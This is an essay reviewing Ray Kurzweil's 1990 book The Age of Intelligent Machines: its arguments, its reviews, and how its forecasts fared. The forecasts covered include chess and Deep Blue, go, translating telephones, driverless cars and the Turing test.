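# Ray Kurzweil's The Age of Intelligent Machines (1990): its argument, its forecasts and their record

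## What the book is and what it argued in 1990

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) is an illustrated history and forecast of artificial intelligence (AI). It was Kurzweil's first book, published by MIT Press. Readers now know it mainly for the forecasts that gave dates, such as its prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 2000. The forecasts come late in the book and rest on an argument about what intelligence requires and how fast computers get cheaper.

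Kurzweil wrote as an inventor with products to sell. As a high-school student he had built a computer that composed music and shown it on the television programme *I've Got a Secret*. By 1990 he had started three companies. Kurzweil Computer Products made reading machines for blind people, which scan a printed page, identify the letters and speak the words aloud. Kurzweil Music Systems made synthesizers, and the game designer Greg Costikyan, reviewing the book in Reason's *Programs for the Future*, credits Kurzweil with the first electronic keyboard to recreate orchestral instruments accurately. Kurzweil Applied Intelligence sold speech recognition software, which turns spoken words into text. Reading machines and speech software both depend on pattern recognition, the identification of things such as letters, spoken words or faces in raw images or sound. Kurzweil discusses pattern recognition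 at length in the book, and he had both first-hand knowledge of the field and a commercial interest in its prospects.

AI was already a business by then. The products that sold were expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. A rule might tell the program that a patient with a certain fever and a certain blood count probably has a certain infection. American Express used an expert system to judge applicants for its charge cards, and Reason reported the company's claim that costly misjudgements fell by 75 percent. Some vendors promised much more. The makers of a product called TIMM announced in a brochure at an AI convention in Austin, "We've built a better brain." Neural networks were also coming back into favour. These are programs made of many simple connected units, which adjust their connections as they learn from examples. The Winter 1988 issue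 of the journal Daedalus, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, includes an essay on neural nets, another on "the new connectionism", and the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "Much Ado About Not Very Much".

### The form of the book

The hardcover runs to 565 large pages. Kurzweil's own chapters start with Greek philosophy, go on through the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census and the computers of the Second World War, and end some way into the twenty-first century. Among them he places 23 essays. He wrote four of these himself and invited other people to write the remaining 19. The guests include the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Margaret Boden, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert, Allen Newell and Edward Feigenbaum, and Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. (Publishers Weekly's *The Age of Intelligent Machines*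 (1992), a notice of the paperback, credits "23 other contributors", apparently by taking the number of essays for the number of guests.)

The Chronology at the back of the book, on pages 465 to 483, is a dated list that begins in the age of the dinosaurs and continues past 1990 with forecasts up to 2070. The Association of American Publishers named the book the Most Outstanding Computer Science Book of 1990, and German and Spanish editions followed in 1993 and 1994.

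### The argument from evolution

Kurzweil struggles at the outset to define his subject. He leans towards Minsky's definition of AI as "the study of computer problems which have not yet been solved" (p. 14). Under that definition, AI can never be finished, because each problem drops out of the field once it is solved. He also finds "no simple definition of intelligence that is satisfactory to most observers" (p. 18). He then asks whether evolution is intelligent, and his answer is the first step of his argument.

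Kurzweil makes this step in the section "Evolution as an Intelligent Process" (pp. 19–21). He credits evolution with some intelligence because it has produced remarkable designs, including the human brain. But it took so long that he puts its IQ at only "infinitesimally greater than zero". The brain works much faster, as the last few thousand years of human invention show. By this measure, evolution has produced something more intelligent than itself, and Kurzweil sees no theoretical reason why the brain could not do the same. He expects that it will, "a sufficient number of decades or centuries into the future".

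This is a reasonable argument about what is possible. It refutes the intuition that a maker must always be cleverer than the thing it makes. But it offers no method or date, and the comparison between evolution and human engineers is loose. Evolution had billions of years and could discard nearly everything it tried, whereas engineers have to get results within a career or a budget. Kurzweil also did not really need to call evolution intelligent. His conclusion holds even if a process with no intelligence produced the brain, because the brain would still be something a lesser designer can produce.

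Kurzweil also has to assume that the brain is a machine, since otherwise another machine might never have the same faculties. He traces the debate over this from Plato to Hubert Dreyfus, a contemporary philosopher and critic of AI (pp. 23–39), and reports the opposing view that only human minds have consciousness and free will.

One of his own essays, "A nor B: The Basis of Intelligence?", concerns a single logical operation. "A nor B" is true only when A and B are both false. This one operation is enough to build all the others:

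- "A nor A" is the same as "not A".
- Negating "A nor B" gives "A or B".
- "(Not A) nor (not B)" gives "A and B".

An engineer can build all of a computer's logic this way, from copies of one very simple part. That makes it easier to believe that neurons, which are also fairly simple individually, could together produce thought. But building logic gates can't show whether neurons work by computing.

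### The Turing test, and what the guests made of it

Without a definition, Kurzweil uses the Turing test, devised by the British mathematician Alan Turing, to judge whether AI has succeeded. A machine passes if a human judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil thought a machine would pass sometime between 2020 and 2070. In "A (Kind of) Turing Test" (pp. 374–79), he gives readers a much narrower version, in which they guess which verses were written by human poets and which by a program of his own.

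Hofstadter is one of several invited authors who complicate Kurzweil's argument. His *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* is a dialogue among three students. One explains that Turing answered yes to the question of whether machines will ever think, rebutting objections one by one. Turing also held that the question as it stands is meaningless because it carries too many emotional connotations, and he tried to put it in calmer terms. Pat, the doubter, finds the expression "thinking machines" confusing and blames advertisements for "intelligent ovens". Later Pat raises a more serious objection, asking why simulated thought should be thought when a simulated hurricane leaves nobody wet. Sandy replies that the havoc is there in the simulation for anyone who looks at it on the right level. Readers who agree with Pat can accept everything Kurzweil forecasts about the test and still deny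 that a machine that passes it will be thinking.

Dennett's essay, "Can Machines Think?", defends the Turing test in a way that is awkward for anyone selling expert systems. Dennett thought the full test extremely hard to pass because the judge may ask about anything, and he worried that people settle for easier tests without noticing. His example is CYRUS, a program that modelled the memory of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. When asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of Israel's prime minister, CYRUS worked out that the two would have been together at a state occasion, and answered yes. Dennett then asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, and the program could answer neither yes nor no. Anyone who had seen only the first exchange would have greatly overestimated the program. People could overestimate a medical or financial expert system in the same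 way if they saw it handle only the cases its authors had in mind.

### What a machine would need

Kurzweil distinguishes logical thinking from pattern recognition, and says that AI has had much more trouble with pattern recognition (p. 224). Costikyan, writing in Reason, illustrates the difference. A program could derive mathematical proofs as early as 1956, but in 1990 a robot that could do the housework was still far out of reach, partly because it would have to tell the cat from the rug.

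Kurzweil explains the difficulty through the board game go, which computers then played badly. He classes go as a "level 3" problem, meaning that no single unifying formula solves it, and puts pattern recognition in the same class (pp. 138–39). He reviews the methods researchers had tried, including perceptrons (early neural networks that gained and then lost favor), later neural nets, and decision trees, which sort a case by asking a series of questions about it. He concludes that none of them is enough alone. Intelligence, he argues, is a hierarchy of many different processes "communicating and influencing each other" (pp. 139–45). This is close to Minsky's idea of a "society of mind", in which many simple agents, none of them intelligent, together produce intelligence.

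A machine also needs organised knowledge. "Facts alone do not constitute knowledge," Kurzweil writes (p. 284). The machine also needs the relationships between the facts, all in a form it can easily look up and revise. Expert systems were the working example, and he describes several in medicine, insurance and car repair (pp. 292–302). Language was harder, and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could follow typed English commands only about a small simulated world of toy blocks (p. 307).

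The remaining ingredient is speed. Kurzweil estimates that human vision does the equivalent of 100 trillion multiplications a second, a billion times the 100,000 that a typical personal computer of the day could do (p. 227). He proposes to close this gap with parallel processing, in which millions or even billions of processes run at once (p. 229), much as neurons do. Parallel processing does not lower the cost of each multiplication, so the plan still depends on the price of hardware.

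### The forecasting premise

In chapter 10, "Visions", Kurzweil turns from what machines can do to what they will do. His premise is that price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys, doubles every 18 to 24 months. With a doubling every 22 months, he gets a factor of about 2,000 in twenty years. Twenty years allows 10.9 such doublings, which gives a factor of a little over 1,900 and rounds to 2,000.

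The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Computing per dollar grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 13.3 | about 10,300 times |
| 22 months | 10.9 | about 1,900 times |
| 24 months | 10 | 1,024 times |

So the two ends of Kurzweil's range differ tenfold after twenty years. His historical evidence fits the faster end. He says computer memory in 1990 cost one hundred-millionth of what it had in 1950 (p. 401), which takes between 26 and 27 halvings, or one every 18 months for forty years.

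By the same arithmetic, closing the billionfold gap he found in vision would take 30 doublings. At 22 months each, that is 55 years, so a personal computer would have the raw speed of human vision in about 2045. Somebody willing to pay for many processors would get there sooner. This may help explain why Kurzweil's forecasts for narrow skills fall within a decade or two of 1990, while the one for the Turing test has a range of fifty years.

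Kurzweil admits that exponential trends end, but he argues that this one still has a long way to run and that computers could become millions of times more powerful than they were in 1990. A million-fold gain takes 20 doublings, or about 37 years at his middle rate. That is long enough to cover his forecasts for the two or three decades after 1990. Beyond that, he is relying on engineers to keep finding new ways to build computers.

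The objection about software is harder to answer. Programs improve far more slowly than chips get cheaper, and even a very fast computer can't see if nobody knows how to program it to. Kurzweil answers that researchers already have many methods that work in principle but run too slowly in practice, so faster hardware will make them usable without any new ideas. That seems right for problems of search and calculation. It is less convincing for pattern recognition, which Kurzweil himself says has no unifying formula and needs many different processes working together. Researchers would still have to find out which processes are needed and how to combine them.

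Kurzweil is optimistic about the effects. He expects machines to take over whole industries but also expects a net gain in jobs (p. 426), and he says that the computer's role in art is "not to displace human creativity but rather to amplify it" (p. 368). The last problem he raises is what people will think of themselves once machines rival and then surpass them (pp. 447–49). In another of the invited essays, the psychologist Sherry Turkle offers some evidence on this from talking to children who grew up with computers. Many of them had stopped thinking that reason makes people special, since computers seemed to have it too, and pointed to feelings instead.

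### The reviews

Critics liked the book's range more than its construction. The philosopher Jay Garfield, reviewing it for The New York Times in September 1990, found Kurzweil "clear, current and informative" on the areas Kurzweil had worked in, but "sloppy and vague" on philosophy, logic and psychology. This complaint matters because the engineering chapters can only show how far people had got, so the case for machine intelligence in principle depends on the philosophical chapters.

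Simson Garfinkel reviewed the book in The Christian Science Monitor on 2 October 1990, under the title *Trying to Make Computers More Like Humans*. He calls it a "tour de force history" but complains that it is "orderly" without being organised, because it treats each invention separately and leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. He also objects that Kurzweil asserts that programs work without showing how. His main charge is that the book misses the difference between the way people solve problems and the way they program computers to solve them. He contrasts Deep Thought, the best chess machine of the time, which evaluated more than 150 million boards before a move, with the chess master Richard Réti, who, when asked how many moves he looked ahead, said, "One. The right one." This last charge seems unfair, because the difference between fast sequential search and human pattern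 recognition is one of Kurzweil's main themes.

The reviewers disagreed about the prose. Garfinkel quoted a line about "extensive recursive search in the problem space" and suggested that readers would need such a search to work out what it meant. Costikyan, in Reason, said that Kurzweil avoids jargon and is clear and often funny, but warned off anyone who did not know what a bit or a floppy was. Costikyan was also much more persuaded than Garfinkel. He found the future Kurzweil describes "weird and wacky" but thought Kurzweil made a good case that it was likely. Despite his complaints, Garfinkel thought the speculative last chapter was the best part of the book.

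Linda Strauss, writing in Science, Technology, & Human Values in 1992, called the book "a rich assemblage of glittering parts, rather awkwardly joined". She argued that Kurzweil cannot say what artificial intelligence is because he cannot say what intelligence is, and that he makes do with the Turing test and Minsky's moving frontier. This weakens his forecasts less than his argument from evolution. Anybody can check whether a computer has won a chess title without a theory of intelligence, but the argument from evolution ranks evolution, brains and future machines on a single scale that Kurzweil never defines. Strauss also thought that he had not considered what his visions would mean for culture and society. He does have a long chapter on work, schools, war and medicine, but it mostly describes what the machines will do in each.

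## The chess forecast and Deep Blue

The chess forecast has the clearest reasoning of any in the 1990 book. Kurzweil believed that programmers already had the right method and lacked only the computing power to use it well. If so, anyone who knew how fast computers were improving could estimate when a machine would beat the world champion.

### How a computer looks ahead

The method is minimax, in which the program chooses a move by searching ahead on the assumption that each side plays its best reply. In his 1999 sequel, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil calls this procedure "Pick Best Move". It lists every legal move, then calls itself to find the opponent's best reply to each one, then the best reply to that, and so on until time runs out. The program then scores the positions it has reached, for example by counting the pieces each side has left.

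Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has three replies to each. High scores are good for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +8 | +3 |
| B | −2, +9, +6 | −2 |

Black will always pick the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth +3 and B is worth −2. White should play A. The +9 is the best result in the table, but Black would never allow it.

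A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Examining A shows that White can be sure of +3. The program then scores Black's first reply to B at −2. Black can therefore hold White to −2 or less in B, whatever the other two replies score. B is worse than A, so the program skips those replies and scores four positions instead of six.

The numbers are much bigger in real chess. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes the work of the team that built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives about 38 legal moves for a typical position, so each extra half-move (one turn by one player) multiplies the work by 38, or by about six with pruning. Since six times six is 36, pruning lets a program look roughly twice as far ahead for the same effort. The work still grows exponentially with pruning, from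 about 2 billion positions at twelve half-moves ahead to 13 billion at thirteen.

This is why exponentially faster hardware improves play only at a steady rate. The sixfold increase in speed needed for each extra half-move takes about 2.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every 22 months, within Kurzweil's range of 18 to 24, each extra half-move takes four years and nine months. Hsu and colleagues also report that since the 1970s each extra half-move had added about 200 points to a program's chess rating, on a scale where an average tournament player has about 1500. Together these figures imply a gain of about 42 points a year from hardware alone.

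### Nine to 54 years

Kurzweil does his own calculation in chapter 4 and reports in chapter 10 that computers will have enough power to beat the champion in "between 9 and 54 years". He expects the wait to be near the short end if designers use many processors in parallel.

Any calculation like this needs to know how many more half-moves the machine has to see, how much each one multiplies the work, and how quickly computing power doubles:

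years = extra half-moves × doublings per half-move × years per doubling

One set of assumptions gives both ends of Kurzweil's range exactly. If searching each additional half-move multiplies the work by eight, it requires three doublings of computing power. At 18 months per doubling, each half-move takes four and a half years, so two take 9 years and twelve take 54. These assumptions are inferred from the size of the range, and other combinations would fit too. On this reading, the range is so wide because nobody knew how many more half-moves a machine would have to search to beat the best human.

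Parallel processors help because they can search different branches of the tree at the same time. A sponsor with enough money can therefore buy more processors instead of waiting for prices to fall.

Kurzweil called chess a "level 2" problem because it has a unifying formula, minimax, and the remaining obstacle is getting enough computing power to apply it deeply. Go and pattern recognition, his level 3 problems, have no such formula. The distinction matters to the forecast because we can use a trend in hardware prices to predict when a problem will be solved only if hardware is the remaining obstacle.

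### 1998 or 2000?

Kurzweil gives the date three times in the 1990 book, always as the end of the century. He writes "by the year 2000" on page 133 and "by the end of the century" in chapter 10, and his *Chronology* entry for 2000 is "The world chess champion is a computer."

Later accounts give 1998 as the predicted year. A March 1999 review of the sequel in The Christian Science Monitor, *'Human' machines*, lists the defeat of the champion "by the year 1998" among the 1990 book's predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) gives the same year and says that Deep Blue won one year earlier than he predicted.

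In the 1999 book, Kurzweil recalls noting in 1990 that the best chess computers were gaining 45 rating points a year while the best humans were gaining almost none. He says this put the crossover at 1998, which was "overly pessimistic by one year". So he got 1998 by extending a trend, but the forecast he printed was 2000.

There may be a second way to arrive at 1998, which is also nine years after 1989, although Kurzweil doesn't give this as his reason. The two methods could well be the same calculation. At four and a half years and 200 points per half-move, a machine gains about 44 points a year, close to his 45.

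Kurzweil's published forecast came true three years before its deadline. The later version makes the forecast look more precise than it was. One could also quibble with the wording, because Deep Blue beat the champion in a match but never held the title. It still seems fair to count the forecast as correct, since people mainly wanted to know whether a machine could beat the best human under normal match conditions.

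### What other people expected

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to Hsu and colleagues, programmers first got machines to follow the rules of chess that same year. Simon and Newell were wrong by 29 years, and Kurzweil thinks this forecast and a later one by Simon made AI researchers reluctant to make predictions for decades.

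The doubters had a better record at first. In 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the international master David Levy won his bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. At a 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, a panel of experts disagreed about whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player.

In January 1988 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, told a reporter there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title. But Kasparov easily won a two-game exhibition against a six-processor version of the machine in October 1989.

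By October 1990, when Hsu and three colleagues published their article, three of the four had moved to IBM and were designing a successor. They planned to combine 1,000 special chips, search a billion positions a second, and win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov told them that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

By the time Kurzweil's book was published, his forecast of 2000 was cautious compared with the builders' own. It may have been bolder when he first made it. The newest chess machine in the Chronology is HiTech, listed under 1986, which suggests that Kurzweil settled on his forecast before Deep Thought beat Larsen and only a few years after the ACM panel failed to agree.

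The builders were five years too optimistic, mostly because the hardware took longer than they hoped. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) say in *Deep Blue* that the first new chips, which arrived in September 1995, had faults, and that the team needed a revised version, which came in January 1996. That left a few weeks before the first match against Kasparov, which he won 4–2 in February.

### The 1997 match

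The rematch, held in Manhattan, ended on 11 May 1997 with Deep Blue winning by 3.5 points to 2.5 (a draw counts as half a point). Hoekenga (2007) describes it game by game in *Mind over Machine*, an MIT science-writing thesis. Kasparov won the first game with an "anticomputer" style, preparing his attacks indirectly so that the machine would not detect them. In the second, he offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take. Deep Blue declined it and continued its own attack, and Kasparov eventually resigned. The next day, people following the match on the internet showed that he could have drawn.

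Kasparov never recovered from losing the second game. He suspected, without real evidence, that a human had intervened, and demanded printouts of the machine's analysis, which IBM handed over only after the match. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, he chose an opening he had not used since 1982, played a move out of order on move seven, and resigned after move 19.

The match is good evidence that a computer had reached the champion's level, which is all the forecast required. It does little to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because a less tired Kasparov might have drawn the second game and avoided his mistake in the sixth.

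### Did hardware do it?

The speeds of the main machines show how fast the hardware improved:

| Machine | Year | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|
| HiTech | 1986 | 120,000 (Hsu and colleagues) or 200,000 (Kurzweil) |
| Deep Thought | 1990 | 750,000 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 126 million on average in the match, 330 million at its peak |

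People usually quote Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second, which Campbell and colleagues give as typical of quiet positions. That is a thousand times Kurzweil's figure for HiTech, or about ten doublings in eleven years, one roughly every 13 months. The lower figures, 120,000 for HiTech and 126 million for Deep Blue, give almost the same ratio.

At 22 months per doubling, eleven years allows only six doublings, a factor of 64. A machine that started at HiTech's speed and followed that trend would have searched about 13 million positions a second in 1997. It would have reached Deep Blue's speed of 200 million in about 2004, seven years after Deep Blue did.

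This doesn't refute Kurzweil's premise about price-performance, because IBM didn't limit itself to a fixed sum. It built a machine with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. Each chip generated moves, searched the last few levels of the tree and scored the results at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, says the chess chips supplied most of the machine's computing power. Kurzweil had correctly predicted that parallel processors would bring the date forward.

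Parallel search also wasted a lot of computing capacity. At full speed, 480 such chips could search about a billion positions a second, the speed the team had promised in 1990, but in the match the machine averaged about an eighth of that. Chips often sat idle waiting for results from elsewhere, or examined branches that a single processor would have pruned. When Campbell and colleagues compared 24 chips with one, the 24 were about 18 times faster in quiet positions but only 7 times faster in sharp tactical ones.

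The special chips had another advantage that Kurzweil's arithmetic did not include. In an ordinary chess program, every piece of chess knowledge added to the scoring takes time to compute and slows the search. Deep Blue's chips scored a position in a fixed time regardless of the number of features, so the designers could add as many as would fit. The 1996 version recognised about 6,400 features and the 1997 version about 8,000, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to the safety of the king. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, the designers wrote that "Chip speed is secondary" and set a goal of including every evaluation term from the chess books.

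The two matches suggest that Deep Blue's scoring of positions mattered as well as its speed. The machine was 1.3 to 2.5 times faster in the second match, which was worth at most half a ply (one player's move) of extra search depth, or about 100 rating points. But its score rose from 2 out of 6 to 3.5 out of 6, a gain of about 180 points. Twelve games are far too few to measure this properly, and Kasparov's state of mind played a part in the second match. Still, the team had decided after 1996 that the search was good enough, and it spent the "vast majority" of the time before the rematch on the scoring, with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as a consultant.

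The rule of 200 points per half-move also seems to have been too high at this level. Hsu and colleagues put Deep Thought's rating at about 2600 and Kasparov's record rating at about 2900. Deep Blue was about 170 times faster than Deep Thought, which should have added nearly three half-moves and raised its rating to about 3170. A player rated that far above Kasparov would be expected to score about five points out of six against him, but Deep Blue scored three and a half.

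Kurzweil was right that minimax and fast hardware would get a machine most of the way to beating the world champion. He was less right to treat computing power as the only thing missing. Closing the remaining gap took years of work by people who knew a great deal about chess, and nobody could have predicted from trends in computer prices how long that would take.

### What people made of it

Kurzweil expected that when a computer became world chess champion, people would think more highly of computers, less highly of themselves, or less highly of chess. He guessed that they would think less of chess, and the guess was a good one. In 1989 Kasparov had said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 but could do neither, so the easiest conclusion was that chess had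 never needed that kind of intelligence.

Kurzweil quotes a professor who drew this conclusion, supposedly after the 1997 match. But his endnote cites a newspaper article from February 1996, so the professor seems to have reached it more than a year before Kasparov lost. Kurzweil replies that, by this reasoning, people will eventually decide that no human activity needs "real" intelligence.

The professor had a point, because Deep Blue did not play chess the way people do. In 1938 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud over positions from real games. As Hoekenga recounts, he found that grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them. They went straight to the good moves because they recognised the kind of position. Deep Blue made up for its weakness at this by searching millions of positions a second, so its victory showed little about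 whether machines could learn to recognise patterns.

### Go

Go was a better test of that. A typical go position has around 250 legal moves, so even with good pruning, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by about 16. That is four doublings, or a little over seven years at 22 months each. Programmers also never wrote a reliable scoring function for go by hand, so a deep search could not reliably evaluate the positions it reached.

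DeepMind's AlphaGo programs beat the top human go players in 2016 and 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. They combined search with deep neural networks, which learned from huge numbers of games to suggest promising moves and judge who was winning. So Kurzweil was right that go would need pattern recognition as well as search, and that it would take longer than chess. But in 1990 he expected level 3 problems to need a hierarchy of many different processes, whereas AlphaGo needed only a few and relied mainly on one general learning method.

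Kurzweil came closer in an appendix to the 1999 sequel, where he suggests tackling hard problems by searching through the possibilities, scoring the final positions with a neural network, and using simulated evolution to design the network. Apart from the evolution, this is roughly how AlphaGo worked. Its successor AlphaZero used a single learning method to master both go and chess, so little remains of Kurzweil's distinction between level 2 and level 3.

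## The other forecasts and how they were scored

Most of the other forecasts in chapter 10 and the Chronology are about machines that understand speech, drive a car or hold a conversation. These abilities depend mostly on pattern recognition, one of Kurzweil's level 3 problems, so hardware prices were a much weaker guide to when machines would gain them than they were for chess.

### What he predicted and when it arrived

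The table lists eleven forecasts in shortened form. "Early 2000s" is Kurzweil's own phrase, and the entries with that label come before the one for 2010 in the Chronology.

| Forecast | Due | State of things then | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant progress towards an assistant that can, for example, write a feasibility report after consulting databases and human experts | 1990s | Office programs offered canned help | About 2025, with AI agents that research and write reports, though they rarely interview anyone |
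| Recognition of faces and voices replaces locks and keys "in many instances" | 1990s | Rare outside secure buildings | Common on phones from 2017, but most doors still have keys |
| Chips with over a billion components | 2000 | Prototype memory chips had that many; Intel's new Pentium 4 processor had 42 million transistors | 2006 for Intel's processors |
| Telephones that translate between two speakers | Early 2000s | Research prototypes | 2014 in a preview for video calls, 2024 for ordinary calls on some phones |
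| Machines that display speech as text for deaf people | Early 2000s | Mostly human operators | About 2019, as free phone apps |
| Robotic exoskeletons that let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs | Early 2000s | Laboratory prototypes | 2014 for walking at home in the US, 2023 for stairs; still rare |
| An answering machine that asks callers what they want and how urgent it is | Early 2000s | Voicemail and keypad menus | 2018, on Google's Pixel phones |
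| A "cybernetic chauffeur" that drives with the help of other cars and sensors on the roads | Early 2000s | No vehicle finished the US military's 2004 desert race for driverless cars | Not in this form |
| A "completely driverless car" | "Well into the first half" of the century | Period still open | 2020, when Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix |
| A personal computer that answers many kinds of question because it knows where to find knowledge | 2010 | Web search did this | On time |
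| A computer passes the Turing test | 2020–2070 | Period still open | Depends on the test |

Nine of these forecasts were due by 2010. The one about finding knowledge came true on time, and the one about chips was right if a prototype memory chip counts. Most of the others came true between 10 and 25 years late. Kurzweil was more accurate about hardware alone. For instance, he expected processors to reach 100 million instructions per second in the early 1990s, and Intel's Pentium did so in 1993.

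The forecasts that came true late mostly needed pattern recognition. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded a long list of Kurzweil's forecasts in 2022, dates usable speech-to-text to about 2013, when it began to use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Kurzweil had argued that faster hardware would make practical the methods that already worked in principle. That is roughly what happened with neural networks, but they needed far more computing power and recorded speech than were available in 2000.

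Kurzweil got the order of his two driving forecasts wrong. He expected cars to drive themselves first on roads fitted with sensors, and only much later on roads without them. Equipped roads make the problem easier, but only governments can rebuild roads, so companies went ahead by putting cameras and maps in their own cars.

Even the clear success depends on which version of the forecast one reads. Google satisfied the Chronology's one-sentence entry for 2010. On pages 432 to 434 Kurzweil goes further, saying the computer will hold a dialogue to clarify what we want, then make "organized and even entertaining presentations" of what it finds. A search engine in 2010 returned a list of links. Chatbots began to hold such dialogues and present their findings this way in late 2022.

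### The translating telephone

Kurzweil names three technologies that a translating telephone needs: speech recognition to turn the caller's words into text, machine translation to put the text into the other language, and speech synthesis to read it aloud. All three existed in 1990, but speech recognition was still limited. A telephone that translates for strangers has to handle a large vocabulary, continuous speech and any speaker, all at once. According to Kurzweil's own Chronology, a speech system in 1987 could do only one of these.

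Errors also accumulate from one stage to the next. If the recogniser gets 95 percent of words right and its mistakes are independent, it will get a whole ten-word sentence right about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). If the translator then handles four out of five of those sentences correctly, fewer than half of all sentences will be translated correctly.

Jay Garfield, in the New York Times review, picked out this forecast and said that Kurzweil overlooked "the mammoth difficulties that confront anyone who tries". Kurzweil did know about at least one of them. His Chronology has an entry for Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument that a program can't translate well unless it understands the world a passage refers to. But Kurzweil gives a date for his forecast without showing how anyone would solve this problem by then.

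Kurzweil made a similar forecast about translating telephones for 2009 in the 1999 book, and he defends it in his 2010 self-review. He points to Jibbigo, an iPhone app released in October 2009 that translated speech between English and Spanish, and says he had predicted translating telephones would be "commonly used", not ubiquitous. Luu, grading the 1990 version, calls the technology "basically hopeless in 2010" and still comically bad in 2022. They disagree partly about quality and partly about what counts as a translating telephone, since Jibbigo helped two people standing next to each other and the 1990 forecast was about "two people across the globe".

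Microsoft previewed translated video calls on Skype in 2014. Samsung built translation into ordinary phone calls in 2024, and in 2025 Google added a version that imitates the caller's own voice. Garfield was therefore right about the date, which Kurzweil had set ten to twenty years too early, but the three-part design turned out to be sound.

### The Turing test

Kurzweil's range of 2020 to 2070 is for a machine passing the Turing test so convincingly that "no reasonable person familiar with the field" will question the result (p. 416). He expected weaker, disputed passes to come first, and wrote a mock news report of one. There were already precedents for these. According to the book's Chronology, psychiatrists in 1971 could not tell a program called PARRY from a paranoid patient, though PARRY only had to seem paranoid.

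Turing himself set a modest target in 1950, predicting that within about fifty years a program would fool an average judge 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questions. According to the self-review, a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges in a 2008 contest, one short of the target.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better test in 2025, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were students and paid online participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt the character of a young person who knows internet culture, judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked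 ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

This easily meets Turing's target, and it happened within Kurzweil's range of dates. It doesn't meet the standard on page 416, because a reasonable person can object that five minutes is short and that the judges had no special skill at catching machines. The rules for the Turing test in Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor are far more demanding. They give each of three judges two hours with every candidate.

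The experiment also casts doubt on the Chronology's claim that a pass "indicates human-level intelligence". GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given the character, although its knowledge and reasoning ability stayed the same, so the judges must have been responding largely to its manner. Manner would matter much less in a two-hour conversation with an expert. The forecast itself has held up well, and its only real weakness is that a fifty-year range made it easy to get right.

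### Thousands of times faster by 2000

In one Chronology entry, Kurzweil forecasts that by 2000 three-dimensional chips and smaller components will help to produce a "multithousand fold improvement in computer power" over a decade earlier. This conflicts with the book's usual rate, at which computing per dollar doubles 5 to 6.7 times in ten years, a gain of between 32 and about 100 times. A gain of 2,000 times in ten years needs 11 doublings, or one every 11 months.

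Kurzweil may have used the wrong period, since chapter 10 gives a factor of about 2,000 for twenty years. He may also have meant total power rather than power per dollar, which would let him count bigger and more expensive machines, but the entry would still be wrong. The fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list in November 2000 was about 83 times faster than the fastest in June 1993, a pace that would bring a gain of nearly 400 times in ten years.

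The three-dimensional chips were late as well. In the self-review, Kurzweil dates the first such circuits to 2001.

### The Web and the Soviet Union

In his 2010 self-review, Kurzweil claims two much broader successes for the 1990 book. He says it predicted "the emergence in the 1990s of a vast, worldwide web of communications" that would connect people to each other and to all human knowledge. He also says it predicted that this network would produce a wave of democratisation that would sweep away the Soviet Union. He reprints the passages he has in mind, so both claims are easy to check.

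The passages about networks are impressive. Kurzweil predicts that children will carry wireless laptops and use them to reach "the great libraries of the world", send each other love notes and hand in their papers (pp. 429–30). Adults will also use portable computers to reach libraries, databases and information services around the world (pp. 432–34). Documents will contain sound and moving pictures, and readers will follow links through them instead of reading in order (p. 428). The reprint's phrase for this is a "complex Web of relationships among ideas", but the capitalized word refers to links between ideas, not to a computer network.

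The dates don't match the later claim. Kurzweil expected a suitable personal computer "around the end of this century" and widespread use in schools by about 2010. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1993 and was very large by 2000. He correctly predicted what people would do with networks but expected it to happen later than it did, which is unusual for him. He also expected cities to become less necessary, but they have kept growing.

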